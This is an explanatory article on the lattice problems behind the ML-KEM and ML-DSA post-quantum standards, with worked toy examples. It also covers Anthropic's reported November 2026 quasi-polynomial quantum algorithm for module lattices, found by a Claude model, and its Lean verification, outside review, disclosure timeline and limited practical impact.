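# Anthropic's November 2026 Lattice Papers: Claude's Quantum Algorithm and the ML-KEM and ML-DSA Standards

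## What are ML-KEM and ML-DSA built on?

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are cryptographic standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 13 August 2024 as FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. ML-KEM lets two computers that share no secret agree on one over an open line. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which show who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. Both are meant to withstand an attacker with a large quantum computer, and both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems of this kind faster than earlier methods when the inputs are extremely large. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm gives no practical attack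 at the sizes used in the standards.

### Why RSA and elliptic curves need replacing

In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. This is safe only while nobody can compute the private key from the public one. RSA, which dates from the late 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into primes. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find how many times someone applied a known operation to a known starting point to reach a given result. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve either problem on an ordinary computer.

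In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could efficiently solve both factoring and discrete logarithms. A register of quantum bits can hold a weighted mixture (a superposition) of a huge number of values, but a measurement returns only one of them. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Shor did this using a repeating pattern found in both problems. In the Amsterdam doctoral thesis *Classical and Quantum Cryptanalysis of Lattices and Codes*, Engelberts (2026) writes that, on a large quantum computer, breaking systems built on these problems would take about as much work as using them. Longer keys do not help much against Shor's algorithm. They do help against the milder threat of Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method that cuts the time for trying every key to roughly its square root, so doubling the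 key length restores the old margin.

No existing quantum computer can carry out Shor's attack on the keys now in use. The replacement started anyway, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, and because changing the cryptography in so many connected systems is slow. According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), the agency opened a public competition in 2016, received 82 candidates and picked the first four for standardisation after three rounds of evaluation. ML-KEM comes from the submission Kyber, and ML-DSA from Dilithium.

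The "KEM" in ML-KEM stands for key-encapsulation mechanism. Alice generates a public encapsulation key and a private decapsulation key, and sends Bob the public one. Bob uses it to generate a fresh secret key and a ciphertext, and sends back the ciphertext. Alice uses her private key to recover the same secret key from the ciphertext. They can then use the shared secret key for conventional encryption, which is far faster than public-key encryption. In ML-DSA, the signer uses a private key to make a signature, and others use the public key to check it. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) lists electronic mail, funds transfer and software distribution among the uses.

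### Lattices and short vectors

Take a few vectors that point in independent directions, call them the basis, and form every sum of whole-number multiples of them. The resulting points make up a lattice. For example, let the basis be (1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 13) and (0, 0, 17). These vectors have lengths of about 3.2, 13.0 and 17. The lattice nevertheless contains a much shorter one:

```
(1, 0, 3) + (0, 1, 13) − (0, 0, 17) = (1, 1, −1)
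```

The vector (1, 1, −1) has length √3, about 1.7, and the only other nonzero point of this lattice that close to the origin is its mirror image, (−1, −1, 1).

The shortest vector problem is to find, given a basis, a nonzero lattice vector of the least possible length, written λ₁. The approximate version accepts any nonzero lattice vector no longer than γ × λ₁, where γ is a factor of at least 1. With γ = 2 in the example, the basis vector (1, 0, 3) is already a valid answer, since its length of about 3.2 is less than twice the minimum of about 1.7.

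Every lattice of two or more dimensions has infinitely many bases. In three dimensions anyone can do this on paper, but in hundreds of dimensions a basis of long vectors helps very little in finding the short ones. Most proposed lattice cryptosystems work in a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions, as Engelberts notes.

The difficulty also depends on γ. For γ = 1, Miklós Ajtai proved in the 1990s that the problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions. This means, roughly, that an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient randomized algorithms for a large class of other problems widely believed to be hard. If γ can grow exponentially with the dimension, algorithms dating back to 1982 find an answer in reasonable time. Cryptography needs a γ between these extremes, one that grows like a fixed power of the dimension. Once γ reaches the square root of the dimension, theorists do not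 expect the problem to be NP-hard. The evidence that it is still difficult is that researchers have tried and failed to find an efficient algorithm. As of mid-2026, the best known algorithms for lattices in general, including quantum ones, took exponential time.

### Learning with errors

A cryptosystem's keys have to be random, so the lattice problem behind it must be hard for a typical key, not just for some lattices. Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is a lattice problem with a natural way of drawing random instances. The solver gets a list of linear equations in some secret numbers, all modulo a whole number q, with a small random error in each right-hand side, and has to find the secret numbers.

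A toy case shows what the errors do. Let q = 17, so that numbers wrap round after 16 as hours do after 12, and let the secret be (3, 5). The row (2, 7) gives 2×3 + 7×5 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17. The row (11, 4) gives 11×3 + 4×5 = 53, which is 2. Without errors, then, the solver sees

```
 2·s₁ + 7·s₂ = 7   (mod 17)
11·s₁ + 4·s₂ = 2   (mod 17)
```

and school algebra is enough. Multiply the upper equation by 4 and the lower one by 7, so that s₂ has the coefficient 28 in both, and subtract the upper from the lower. That leaves 69·s₁ = −14, which modulo 17 reads s₁ = 3, and s₂ = 5 follows.

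Adding an error of +1 to the upper equation and −1 to the lower changes the right-hand sides to 8 and 1. The same steps now give s₁ = 7×1 − 4×8 = −25, which is 9 modulo 17, and then s₂ = 1. The answer (9, 1) is far from the correct one, (3, 5). Elimination multiplied the errors by 4 and 7 before combining them, so two errors of size 1 became 7×(−1) − 4×1 = −11, which is large enough modulo 17 to make the answer useless. In his survey *The Learning with Errors Problem*, Regev explains that the same thing happens at full size, where elimination has to combine about as many equations as there are unknowns and the errors grow until essentially no information remains.

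More equations determine the secret but don't make it easy to find. If every error is −1, 0 or 1, nine different secrets fit the two noisy equations above. Adding a third row, (13, 5), with right-hand side 13 and no error, leaves only (3, 5). A solver could find it by trying all 17² = 289 candidates, but with N secret numbers there are q^N candidates, too many to try when N is large. Regev reports a cleverer method by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which collects an enormous number of equations and looks for small groups of them that add up to something simple. Its running time still grows exponentially with N.

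For each possible secret, the three exact right-hand sides form a point. These points, together with every point that differs from one of them by multiples of 17, make up the lattice from the previous section, with basis (1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 13) and (0, 0, 17). The true secret corresponds to the lattice point (7, 2, 13). The published values, (8, 1, 13), are at a distance of √2 from it, and no other lattice point is as near. Solving LWE means finding the lattice point to which the errors were added. Cryptographers call this task bounded distance decoding when the published point is guaranteed to be close enough to the lattice for the answer to be unique.

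Regev also proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate short-vector problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Chris Peikert later found a version of the proof in which the resulting algorithm needs no quantum computer. Results of this type are the main theoretical reason to trust LWE, but they assume that the lattice problems are hard. If someone found an efficient algorithm for those problems, the results would no longer give any assurance about LWE.

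LWE leads to a simple encryption scheme. Suppose Alice has published the three noisy equations and Bob wants to send her a single bit. He adds the equations with rows (2, 7) and (13, 5), which gives the row (15, 12) and the right-hand side 8 + 13 = 21, or 4 modulo 17. To encrypt a 0, he sends Alice this row with the 4. To encrypt a 1, he first adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side and sends the row with 12. Alice knows the secret, so she can compute the exact right-hand side, 15×3 + 12×5 = 105, or 3 modulo 17. She decodes 4 as a 0 because it is close to 3, and 12 as a 1 because it is as far from 3 as a number modulo 17 can be. An eavesdropper without the secret has to tell a nearly correct equation from a badly wrong one, which at full size appears to be as hard as LWE.

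ML-KEM refines this scheme and adds the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, which turns encryption into key agreement and protects against attackers who submit ciphertexts they made themselves. ML-KEM's secrets and errors have coefficients within 2 or 3 of zero. Lyubashevsky (2024) notes in *Basic Lattice Cryptography* that Kyber generates its errors by adding random bits because this is sometimes faster in practice than drawing numbers uniformly from a range.

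### One polynomial in place of a matrix

In plain LWE, publishing N equations in N unknowns takes N² coefficients, which Regev gives as the reason schemes built on LWE tend to have large keys. Lyubashevsky traces the solution to two lines of work from the 1990s. Ajtai's constructions had a security proof but were completely impractical. NTRU, a cryptosystem that computes with polynomials, was fast but had no such proof, and researchers later weakened or broke several of its relatives. In the following decade, cryptographers worked out which algebraic structure would give both speed and a proof.

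The idea is to let one row of coefficients determine many others. Read the row (2, 7) from the toy case as the polynomial 2 + 7x and the secret (3, 5) as 3 + 5x, and multiply them under the rule x² = −1:

```
(2 + 7x)(3 + 5x) = 6 + 31x + 35x² = −29 + 31x = 5 + 14x   (mod 17)
```

The same two numbers come out if one multiplies the vector (3, 5) by the matrix with rows (2, −7) and (7, 2). So the pair 2 and 7 has fixed all four entries of a matrix. With polynomials of four coefficients a₀ to a₃ and the rule x⁴ = −1, the matrix looks like this:

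```
a₀  −a₃  −a₂  −a₁
a₁   a₀  −a₃  −a₂
a₂   a₁   a₀  −a₃
a₃   a₂   a₁   a₀
```

Each column is the column to its left shifted down one place, and the entry that drops off the bottom returns at the top with its sign changed. This shift is multiplication by x, which raises every power by one and turns x⁴ into −1.

In general, a polynomial has n coefficients, the rule is x^n = −1, and the n coefficients represent an n by n matrix. The number n is called the ring degree. Both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, so 256 numbers represent a matrix with 65,536 entries. NIST also built a variant of the Fourier transform into both standards, which makes multiplication faster.

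Ring-LWE is LWE with polynomials in place of numbers. The secret is a polynomial s. The public data are a pair of polynomials, a random polynomial a and the sum of a·s and an error polynomial with small coefficients. In the toy case, an error of 1 − x would turn the product 5 + 14x into 6 + 13x, and an attacker would see 2 + 7x and 6 + 13x. One such pair contains n noisy equations.

In Module-LWE, the version in the two standards, the secret is a list of k polynomials, and a k by k grid of polynomials replaces the matrix. The number k is called the module rank. The secret holds n × k unknown numbers, and the grid takes k² × n numbers to write down, compared with k² × n² for an unstructured matrix of the same size. Module-LWE ranges from plain LWE, where n = 1, to Ring-LWE, where k = 1. All three versions of ML-KEM use n = 256 and q = 3,329, but each has a different k.

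ML-DSA applies the same building blocks to signatures. The private key consists of two lists of polynomials with small coefficients, s₁ and s₂. The public key consists of a grid A and the list t = A·s₁ + s₂, which is a Module-LWE instance with s₂ as the error. To sign, the signer picks a random list y, derives a challenge polynomial c by hashing A·y (in rounded form) together with the message, and computes z = y + c·s₁. Without a further check, z would be slightly biased in a way that depends on the secret, so the signer discards any z with coefficients outside a set range and starts again with a new y. NIST also describes ways to save space, such as sending a 256-bit seed that regenerates A instead of sending A in full.

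Forging a signature involves a related problem called Short Integer Solution (SIS). The goal is to find small whole numbers, not all zero, such that multiplying the given rows by them and adding the results gives zero modulo q. For the toy rows, 3×(2, 7) − 4×(11, 4) − 1×(13, 5) equals (−51, 0), which is (0, 0) modulo 17, so (3, −4, −1) is a solution. ML-DSA relies on both Module-LWE and a nonstandard variant of the module version of SIS.

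A power-of-two cyclotomic ring consists of polynomials with whole-number coefficients under the rule x^n = −1, where n is a power of two. This choice of n ensures that x^n + 1 does not factor into smaller polynomials with rational coefficients. Under the more obvious rule x^n = 1, the corresponding polynomial x^n − 1 is always divisible by x − 1. An attacker could therefore set x = 1 without contradicting the rule, which would reduce every polynomial to the sum of its coefficients. A Ring-LWE equation would then have one unknown number, with few enough possible values to try them all. This would let the attacker tell the public data from random noise, which is enough to make an encryption scheme insecure.

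The compact form gives the lattice symmetries that a random lattice lacks. In the Ring-LWE case, if (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) belongs to the lattice, then so does (x₂, …, xₙ, −x₁). Regev wrote in the survey that nobody knew how to exploit this symmetry, and that lattice problems took as long to solve with it as without it. He also raised the possibility that the structured problems are easier and that someone might discover algorithms to show it. The proofs do not rule this out, because NIST states that the hardness of Module-LWE rests on the presumed hardness of problems in module lattices, which have the symmetry too. According to Ryan, the most practical attacks still treat structured lattices as if they were unstructured, and the new quantum algorithm benefits from the structure only at ring degrees far above those in the standards. Schemes built on unstructured lattices avoid this possible weakness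 but need larger keys.

### How cost grows

Whether an algorithm threatens a cryptosystem depends on how much computation it needs, which cryptographers describe in two ways. One is asymptotic, which describes how the computation grows as the input size n becomes very large. The usual classes run from slow growth to fast.

- Polynomial cost grows like n^c for some fixed c. If n doubles, the cost rises by a fixed factor, for instance fourfold for n².
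- Quasi-polynomial cost has the form n^(polylog n), where "polylog n" is a fixed power of the logarithm of n. The exponent is no longer constant, but it creeps up very slowly. An example is n^(log n).
- Subexponential cost has the form 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is anything that falls further and further behind n. An example is 2^√n. Quasi-polynomial algorithms meet this definition too, but people mostly use the word for slower ones.
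- Exponential cost grows like 2^(cn) for a fixed c above zero. Each time n increases by a certain fixed amount, the cost doubles.

Designers of lattice cryptography want the best attack to take exponential time, so that a modest increase in problem size adds far more work for the attacker than for the honest user. A polynomial-time attack leaves no such margin, and RSA will face one once quantum computers arrive.

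The classes rank algorithms only for large enough inputs. The table gives the value of one formula from each class, with logarithms to base 2.

| n | n² | n^(log n) | 2^√n | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^16 | 2^64 | 2^16 | 2^256 |
| 4,096 | 2^24 | 2^144 | 2^64 | 2^4,096 |
| 65,536 | 2^32 | 2^256 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^40 | 2^400 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,048,576 |

At n = 256, the quasi-polynomial formula is 2^48 times larger than the subexponential one, although it belongs to the better class. The two are equal at n = 65,536, and beyond that the quasi-polynomial formula is smaller by an ever wider margin. Another quasi-polynomial formula, n^((log n)²), equals 2^512 at n = 256, far more than even the exponential 2^256. These formulas were chosen to show the effect, and none of them describes an actual attack. Actual algorithms also have constant factors, which can be enormous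 but are left out of asymptotic notation.

An asymptotic statement alone therefore doesn't tell us how much computation an attack needs at n = 256. Cryptographers have to work that out separately, using all the real parameters, and they call the result the concrete cost. For example, Engelberts, Léo Ducas and Johanna Loyer proved that a non-quantum algorithm solves the form of SIS that matters for ML-DSA in subexponential time, for parameter ranges where all earlier provable algorithms needed exponential time. At the sizes ML-DSA uses, the best practical attacks are still significantly faster, even though they take exponential time.

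## What did Anthropic publish, and how was it found and checked?

Anthropic's main paper is titled *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices*. "Galactic" refers to the algorithms' main limitation, which is that they outperform their rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

The paper covers integral lattices and module lattices. In an integral lattice, the dot product of any two vectors is a whole number. The toy lattice with basis (1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 13) and (0, 0, 17) is integral because all its coordinates are whole numbers. Module lattices are the structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on. The new algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices in time that is quasi-polynomial in the ring degree n when the module rank k is fixed.

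Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three papers support the security of unstructured lattices, the slower alternative with larger keys. Anthropic put all four papers in formal-math, its public GitHub repository, along with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

*Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Claude's quantum algorithm had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Otto, Anthropic still calls them two of "the strongest public key algorithms available". These statements are compatible because the first concerns what researchers might eventually build on the result, and the second concerns the attacks known today.

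### Claude's part in the work

An internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the results, and AI models also wrote the Lean proofs, according to the repository as summarised in iFynx's *Did Claude Break Post-Quantum Encryption?* (2026). Otto refers to more than one unreleased Claude model and describes the research as part of Anthropic's effort to test what its systems can do. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said it tests its models on cryptography to learn what they can do before it releases them, and to find weaknesses early so that defenders have time to act.

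Much less is public about what people did. Anthropic sent drafts to outside experts, and Otto reports that the company tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. Neither Otto nor iFynx names the model or reports who chose the problem, whether anyone suggested an approach, how many attempts failed or how much computing the search took. The release shows that a Claude model can find a result like this, but without those details it's hard to tell how much help the model needed or how often it would succeed.

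The missing details also affect how to interpret Anthropic's negative findings. Anthropic said it had found no better classical attack (one that runs on an ordinary computer) on any mainstream lattice cryptosystem, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, reported these findings in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). A failed search is better evidence of security if the searcher tried hard. CIRG asked AI labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

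### What the Lean proofs settle

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement that uses them, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps and the axioms of mathematics. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is a theorem, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

The repository presents the Lean code as a formalisation of all four papers. According to iFynx, it covers 132 main statements, which Anthropic checked with a tool called Comparator. Comparator guards against some ways that Lean code can appear to prove more than it does, such as a gap in a proof marked "sorry", which produces only a warning, or a convenient fact assumed as an extra axiom. It checks that the submitted proofs establish exactly the statements in a reference file, using only permitted axioms. A reader can then see what has been proved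 by studying the statements and definitions, without reading the proofs, which are usually far longer.

Someone still has to read the statements, because a correct theorem can say something other than what its author intended. Here is a small example:

```
theorem seven (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

In words, if n is one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and n is less than 0, then n equals 7. Lean accepts the proof because no such n exists, so the theorem is true but useless. Contradictory conditions can be much harder to notice in a longer statement. Definitions can cause trouble too. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 when both numbers have type ℕ, because that type has no negative numbers. A theorem about a quantum algorithm depends on many more definitions, including what qualifies as a quantum computation and how to count its steps.

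Richard DeMillo, a co-author of a well-known 1979 critique of formal program verification, writes in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that "formal correctness does not establish equivalence to every published claim". He also links to a file named "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Where a paper's wording differs from its Lean version, the computer has checked only the Lean version. This is a reason to compare the two, but DeMillo's short post does not identify an error in any of the four papers.

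A few weeks before the release, the mathematics blog Xena published a post about AI-written Lean code in general. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that such code carries an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests on it first. The post was prompted by 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of those papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. The kernel catches this kind of error, but it is itself a program, and the post notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof.

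A Lean proof of an asymptotic theorem also doesn't establish the computing resources a concrete attack would need. CIRG had to estimate those separately, with help from AI models.

### From drafts to publication

Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. By the following week, people outside this group were discussing a possible breakthrough, and readers of the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson's blog asked him about it. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Now It Can Be Told* that he told them he had heard of an important development that posed no imminent danger to encryption. He also told them he had heard more alarming rumours, which he could neither trace nor dismiss. Critics on social media accused him of spreading panic.

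On Saturday 28 November, the Guardian reported rumours of significant cryptographic findings at leading AI labs. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) recounts one version, in which researchers had found a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers. Such a method could expose data protected by RSA. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the same day that no public information confirmed this and that it knew of no immediate practical threat. Anthropic did not reply when Otto asked about the rumours.

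The main paper's title then leaked as a cryptographic hash, which Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted on X. A hash function turns any text into a short, random-looking string, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. Once the title became public, anyone could hash it and compare the result with Hoskinson's string to confirm that he had known the title beforehand.

This method is weak because anyone can check guesses in the same way. A paper title is mostly standard terms from its field, so there are far fewer plausible titles than random strings of the same length. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate guesses until one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, then revealing the string later.

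Aaronson gave the title on his blog around midday on Monday 30 November. He first described Hoskinson as one of the many cryptographers briefed on the work but later changed this to "a cryptocurrency executive", so it is unclear how Hoskinson knew the title. The guessed title ended with "of Small Rank Over Power-of-Two Cyclotomic Rings", which describes the lattices more precisely than the published title does, and it did not contain the word "galactic".

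Anthropic published the papers late that day. Aaronson had asked earlier why the company didn't release the main paper once rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat. Waiting allowed outside cryptographers to study the work, and CIRG's assessment carries the same date as the release. But the delay also gave people a weekend to speculate about attacks far more serious than the one in the paper.

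### Who the reviewers are

CIRG became public that weekend. It has 21 members from universities, research institutions and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They serve in a personal capacity, so their assessments do not commit their employers. CIRG says it advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and plan for cryptographic resilience.

The members include several of the best-known researchers on lattices, among them Daniele Micciancio, Phong Nguyen and Chris Peikert. Peikert found the version of Regev's proof that needs no quantum computer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both Kyber and Dilithium, the submissions that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so he knows the standards very well but also has a stake in their reputation. Other members work in different areas, such as Ryan Williams of MIT, who studies computational complexity.

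Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced CIRG, which led some people to connect it with the company. On 29 November he wrote that the group was independent and "not an Anthropic group". At the time, its website listed a forthcoming statement, and the group had not said whether its work was related to the rumours. The statement was its assessment of Anthropic's papers, which the company had shared with several members on 16 November. Otto notes that the website does not specify how CIRG chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority. NIST still makes the decisions about the standards. Other cryptographers need not rely on CIRG's independence, because they can examine the published algorithm and make their own estimates.

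### The separate announcements of December

Two days after the release, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate transition to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the call, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026), which also covers the lattice papers. The NSA was referring to discoveries other than Claude's quantum algorithm.

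Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are not an immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They also confirmed that the NSA's announcement had referred to these findings.

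The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so it neither confirms nor rules out the rumour about factoring. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. By contrast, Anthropic published the lattice algorithm in full.

The lattice papers slightly reduce long-term confidence in two of the new standards, whereas the undisclosed weaknesses are a reason to leave older cryptography sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to move critical systems earlier.

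## Which lattice problem does the quantum algorithm solve, and how fast?

CIRG gives a precise short statement of the main result. The quantum algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices of rank k over power-of-two cyclotomic rings of degree n, in time

```
n^(poly(k) · log n)
```

apart from factors that are polynomial in the length of the input. When k is fixed, this simplifies to n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial. The problems include "some versions" of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

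This is narrower than the first public description. Before he had seen the paper, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. CIRG's statement supports that only for some versions of the two problems, and only asymptotically, as n grows while k stays small.

### Short and close vectors in module lattices

Each point of a module lattice is a list of polynomials. Multiplying every polynomial in the list by the same polynomial gives another point of the lattice. For a small example, take n = 2, q = 17 and the polynomial 2 + 7x from the Ring-LWE example, and collect all pairs (u, v) in which v equals (2 + 7x)·u modulo 17. One of them is

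```
u = 2 + x
v = (2 + 7x)(2 + x) = 4 + 16x + 7x² = −3 − x   (mod 17)
```

The coefficients of this pair form the vector (2, 1, −3, −1). Its length is √15, about 3.9, and no nonzero lattice point is closer to the origin. Multiplying both polynomials by x gives (−1, 2, 1, −3), which has the same length. The lattice has rank 2, because its points are pairs of polynomials, and dimension 4, because each polynomial has two coefficients. In general the dimension is n × k.

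Several problems from cryptography are questions about such lattices. In Ring-LWE, the published noisy product is b = a·s + e. The lattice of pairs (u, a·u) contains the point (s, a·s), which differs from (0, b) by s in the first entry and e in the second. If s and e have small coefficients, as they do in ML-KEM, this lattice point is unusually close to (0, b), and finding it reveals the secret. The module version of SIS is the problem of finding a short vector in a lattice of the same general kind. In the NTRU problem, the person who makes the key hides an exceptionally short vector in a lattice of rank 2, and the attacker has to find it. Ryan notes that FN-DSA, another NIST signature scheme, relies on NTRU, and that the new result could affect its security analysis too.

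CIRG mentions only Ring-LWE and Module-LWE by name. According to EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026), the venture capital firm a16z says the algorithm targets the module versions of both LWE and SIS. If so, it would be relevant both to recovering an ML-DSA private key and to forging a signature. But SIS also has many versions, which differ in how small the solution must be, and it is unclear from a16z's description which of them the algorithm solves.

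A Module-LWE instance with k secret polynomials and k equations leads to a lattice of rank 2k. Ring-LWE, for example, has one secret polynomial, so k = 1, and the lattice of pairs above has rank 2. CIRG uses k for both the number of secret polynomials and the rank of the lattice. The form of the running time is the same either way, since a polynomial in 2k is also a polynomial in k, but anyone putting numbers into a more exact formula would need to know which quantity k stands for.

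### Conditions on the ring, the modulus and the errors

The stated running time is for power-of-two cyclotomic rings, where x^n = −1. According to Ryan, NIST's lattice schemes all use these rings, with degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. Some other schemes use different rings. One version of NTRU Prime, for example, uses the rule x^761 = x + 1 because its designers wanted to avoid some of the symmetries of cyclotomic rings. CIRG gives no running time for rings like this one, so the result is not evidence that they are weak or that they are safe.

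The phrase "some versions" matters because LWE is a family of problems. Its versions differ in the modulus q, the size of the errors, the distribution of the secret, the number of equations, and whether the solver must find the secret or only distinguish the equations from random ones. Ryan says the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds.

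The toy case of plain LWE, where elimination failed with q = 17, shows why the modulus and the errors matter together. Let q be 1,009 instead, and keep the secret (3, 5) and the errors of +1 and −1. The noisy equations are

```
 2·s₁ + 7·s₂ = 42   (mod 1,009)
11·s₁ + 4·s₂ = 52   (mod 1,009)
```

Multiplying the lower equation by 7 and the upper by 4, then subtracting, gives 69·s₁ = 196, with a combined error of −11. The solver doesn't know this error, only that its size is at most 4 + 7 = 11, so the true value of 69·s₁ must be between 185 and 207. If the secret numbers are between 0 and 16, as before, only s₁ = 3 fits, because 69 × 3 = 207. With q = 17, those 23 consecutive numbers include every possible remainder, so no value of s₁ can be ruled out.

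At full size, too, LWE gets easier as the errors shrink relative to q. In Regev's proof, if the errors are about a fraction α of q and there are N unknowns, the corresponding short-vector problem has an approximation factor γ of roughly N/α. Smaller errors give a larger γ, and so an easier lattice problem. An algorithm that finds only moderately short vectors can therefore solve LWE when the errors are small enough but fail when they are larger.

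Designers have to balance this ratio against the number of unknowns. ML-KEM has q = 3,329 and ML-DSA has q = 8,380,417, but the secrets and errors in both have coefficients of at most 4 in absolute value. All else equal, the larger modulus would make ML-DSA's private keys easier to recover. ML-DSA compensates by using more polynomials. Its smallest version has four in the list s₁, while ML-KEM's smallest version has two in its secret.

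CIRG and Ryan do not give the range of moduli and error sizes for which the theorem holds, but CIRG writes that the quantum security of the standards would increase much more slowly than people had believed "if these standards were scaled up in a certain way". This suggests that the result applies to some variants of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with much larger n, and not just to artificial instances with tiny errors. CIRG's short description does not specify how q and the errors would have to change along with n.

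### How the running time grows with n

The formula is easier to read as a power of 2. Since n equals 2^(log₂ n), the running time can be rewritten as

```
n^(poly(k) · log n) = 2^(poly(k) · (log₂ n)²)
```

when the logarithm has base 2. The ring degree affects the exponent only through the square of its logarithm. The best earlier algorithms for lattices in general have an exponent that grows in proportion to the dimension, and for a fixed rank the dimension is proportional to n. The table compares the two kinds of exponent. It illustrates growth only and does not give the cost of any attack.

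| n | (log₂ n)² | An exponent proportional to n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 256 |
| 512 | 81 | 512 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 2,048 | 121 | 2,048 |

The degree of a power-of-two ring can't rise gradually, since the next size after 256 is 512. Successive doublings of the degree add 17, 19 and 21 to the quasi-polynomial exponent in the middle column, and each one doubles the exponent in the right-hand column. From the first row to the last, the middle exponent not quite doubles, while the right-hand exponent becomes eight times as large.

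This means a designer has to increase n much more to gain the same security. Doubling n is enough to double an exponent proportional to n, but not one proportional to (log₂ n)². At n = 256, (log₂ n)² is 64, and the first power of two at which it is at least 128 is n = 4,096. For a fixed rank and modulus, the keys would be about 16 times as large. Doubling (log₂ n)² again, to 256, would take n = 65,536.

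The algorithm is one of the faster kinds in the quasi-polynomial class, because for a fixed rank the exponent of n contains only the first power of log n. Its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it is not efficient in the sense that Shor's factoring algorithm is.

The notation O(log n) means that, once n is large enough, the exponent of n is at most some constant C times log n. Constant factors usually just multiply a running time, but C is in the exponent, so increasing it from 1 to 20 raises the whole running time to its 20th power. The running time at any particular n can therefore vary enormously with C, but the pattern in the table stays the same because changing C multiplies every entry in the middle column by the same number.

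The base of the logarithm changes the value of n^(log n). For n = 256, the value is 2^64 with base 2, about 2^44 with natural logarithms and about 2^19 with base 10. In asymptotic notation, all three are written as n^(O(log n)).

CIRG's formula also omits polynomial factors in the input length, which is the number of bits needed to write the problem down. This length grows with the number of digits in the modulus q, which takes 12 bits to write when q is 3,329 and 23 when q is 8,380,417. For large n these factors are small compared with n^(log n), but they can still make a real computation much longer.

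### How the running time grows with k

The term poly(k) stands for a polynomial in the rank k, and CIRG does not say which polynomial. Because it is in the exponent, the running time rises steeply with k. If the polynomial were k², for example, doubling the rank from 2 to 4 would raise the running time from n^(4 log n) to its fourth power, n^(16 log n). In an update that Tsai quotes, Aaronson calls this dependence the most important new information from the published paper. He says that for a fixed n, the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank.

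The geometry of module lattices gives some idea why a higher rank would make the structure less useful. Multiplication by x moves coefficients within each polynomial but never from one polynomial to another. One short vector therefore yields n short vectors in independent directions, namely itself and its products with x, x² and so on up to x^(n−1). At rank k = 1 these span the whole lattice space, but at k = 2 they span only half of its dimensions and at k = 4 a quarter, so the symmetry accounts for less of the lattice as the rank grows. Plain LWE is the extreme case, with n = 1 and no such symmetry.

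The algorithm's running time can therefore differ greatly between two lattices of the same dimension. For example, a lattice with n = 16,384 and k = 4 and one with n = 256 and k = 256 both have dimension 65,536. If poly(k) were k, an assumption made only for illustration, the exponent would be 4 × 14² = 784 for the first lattice and 256 × 8² = 16,384 for the second. An algorithm that ignored the structure would treat both as lattices of dimension 65,536.

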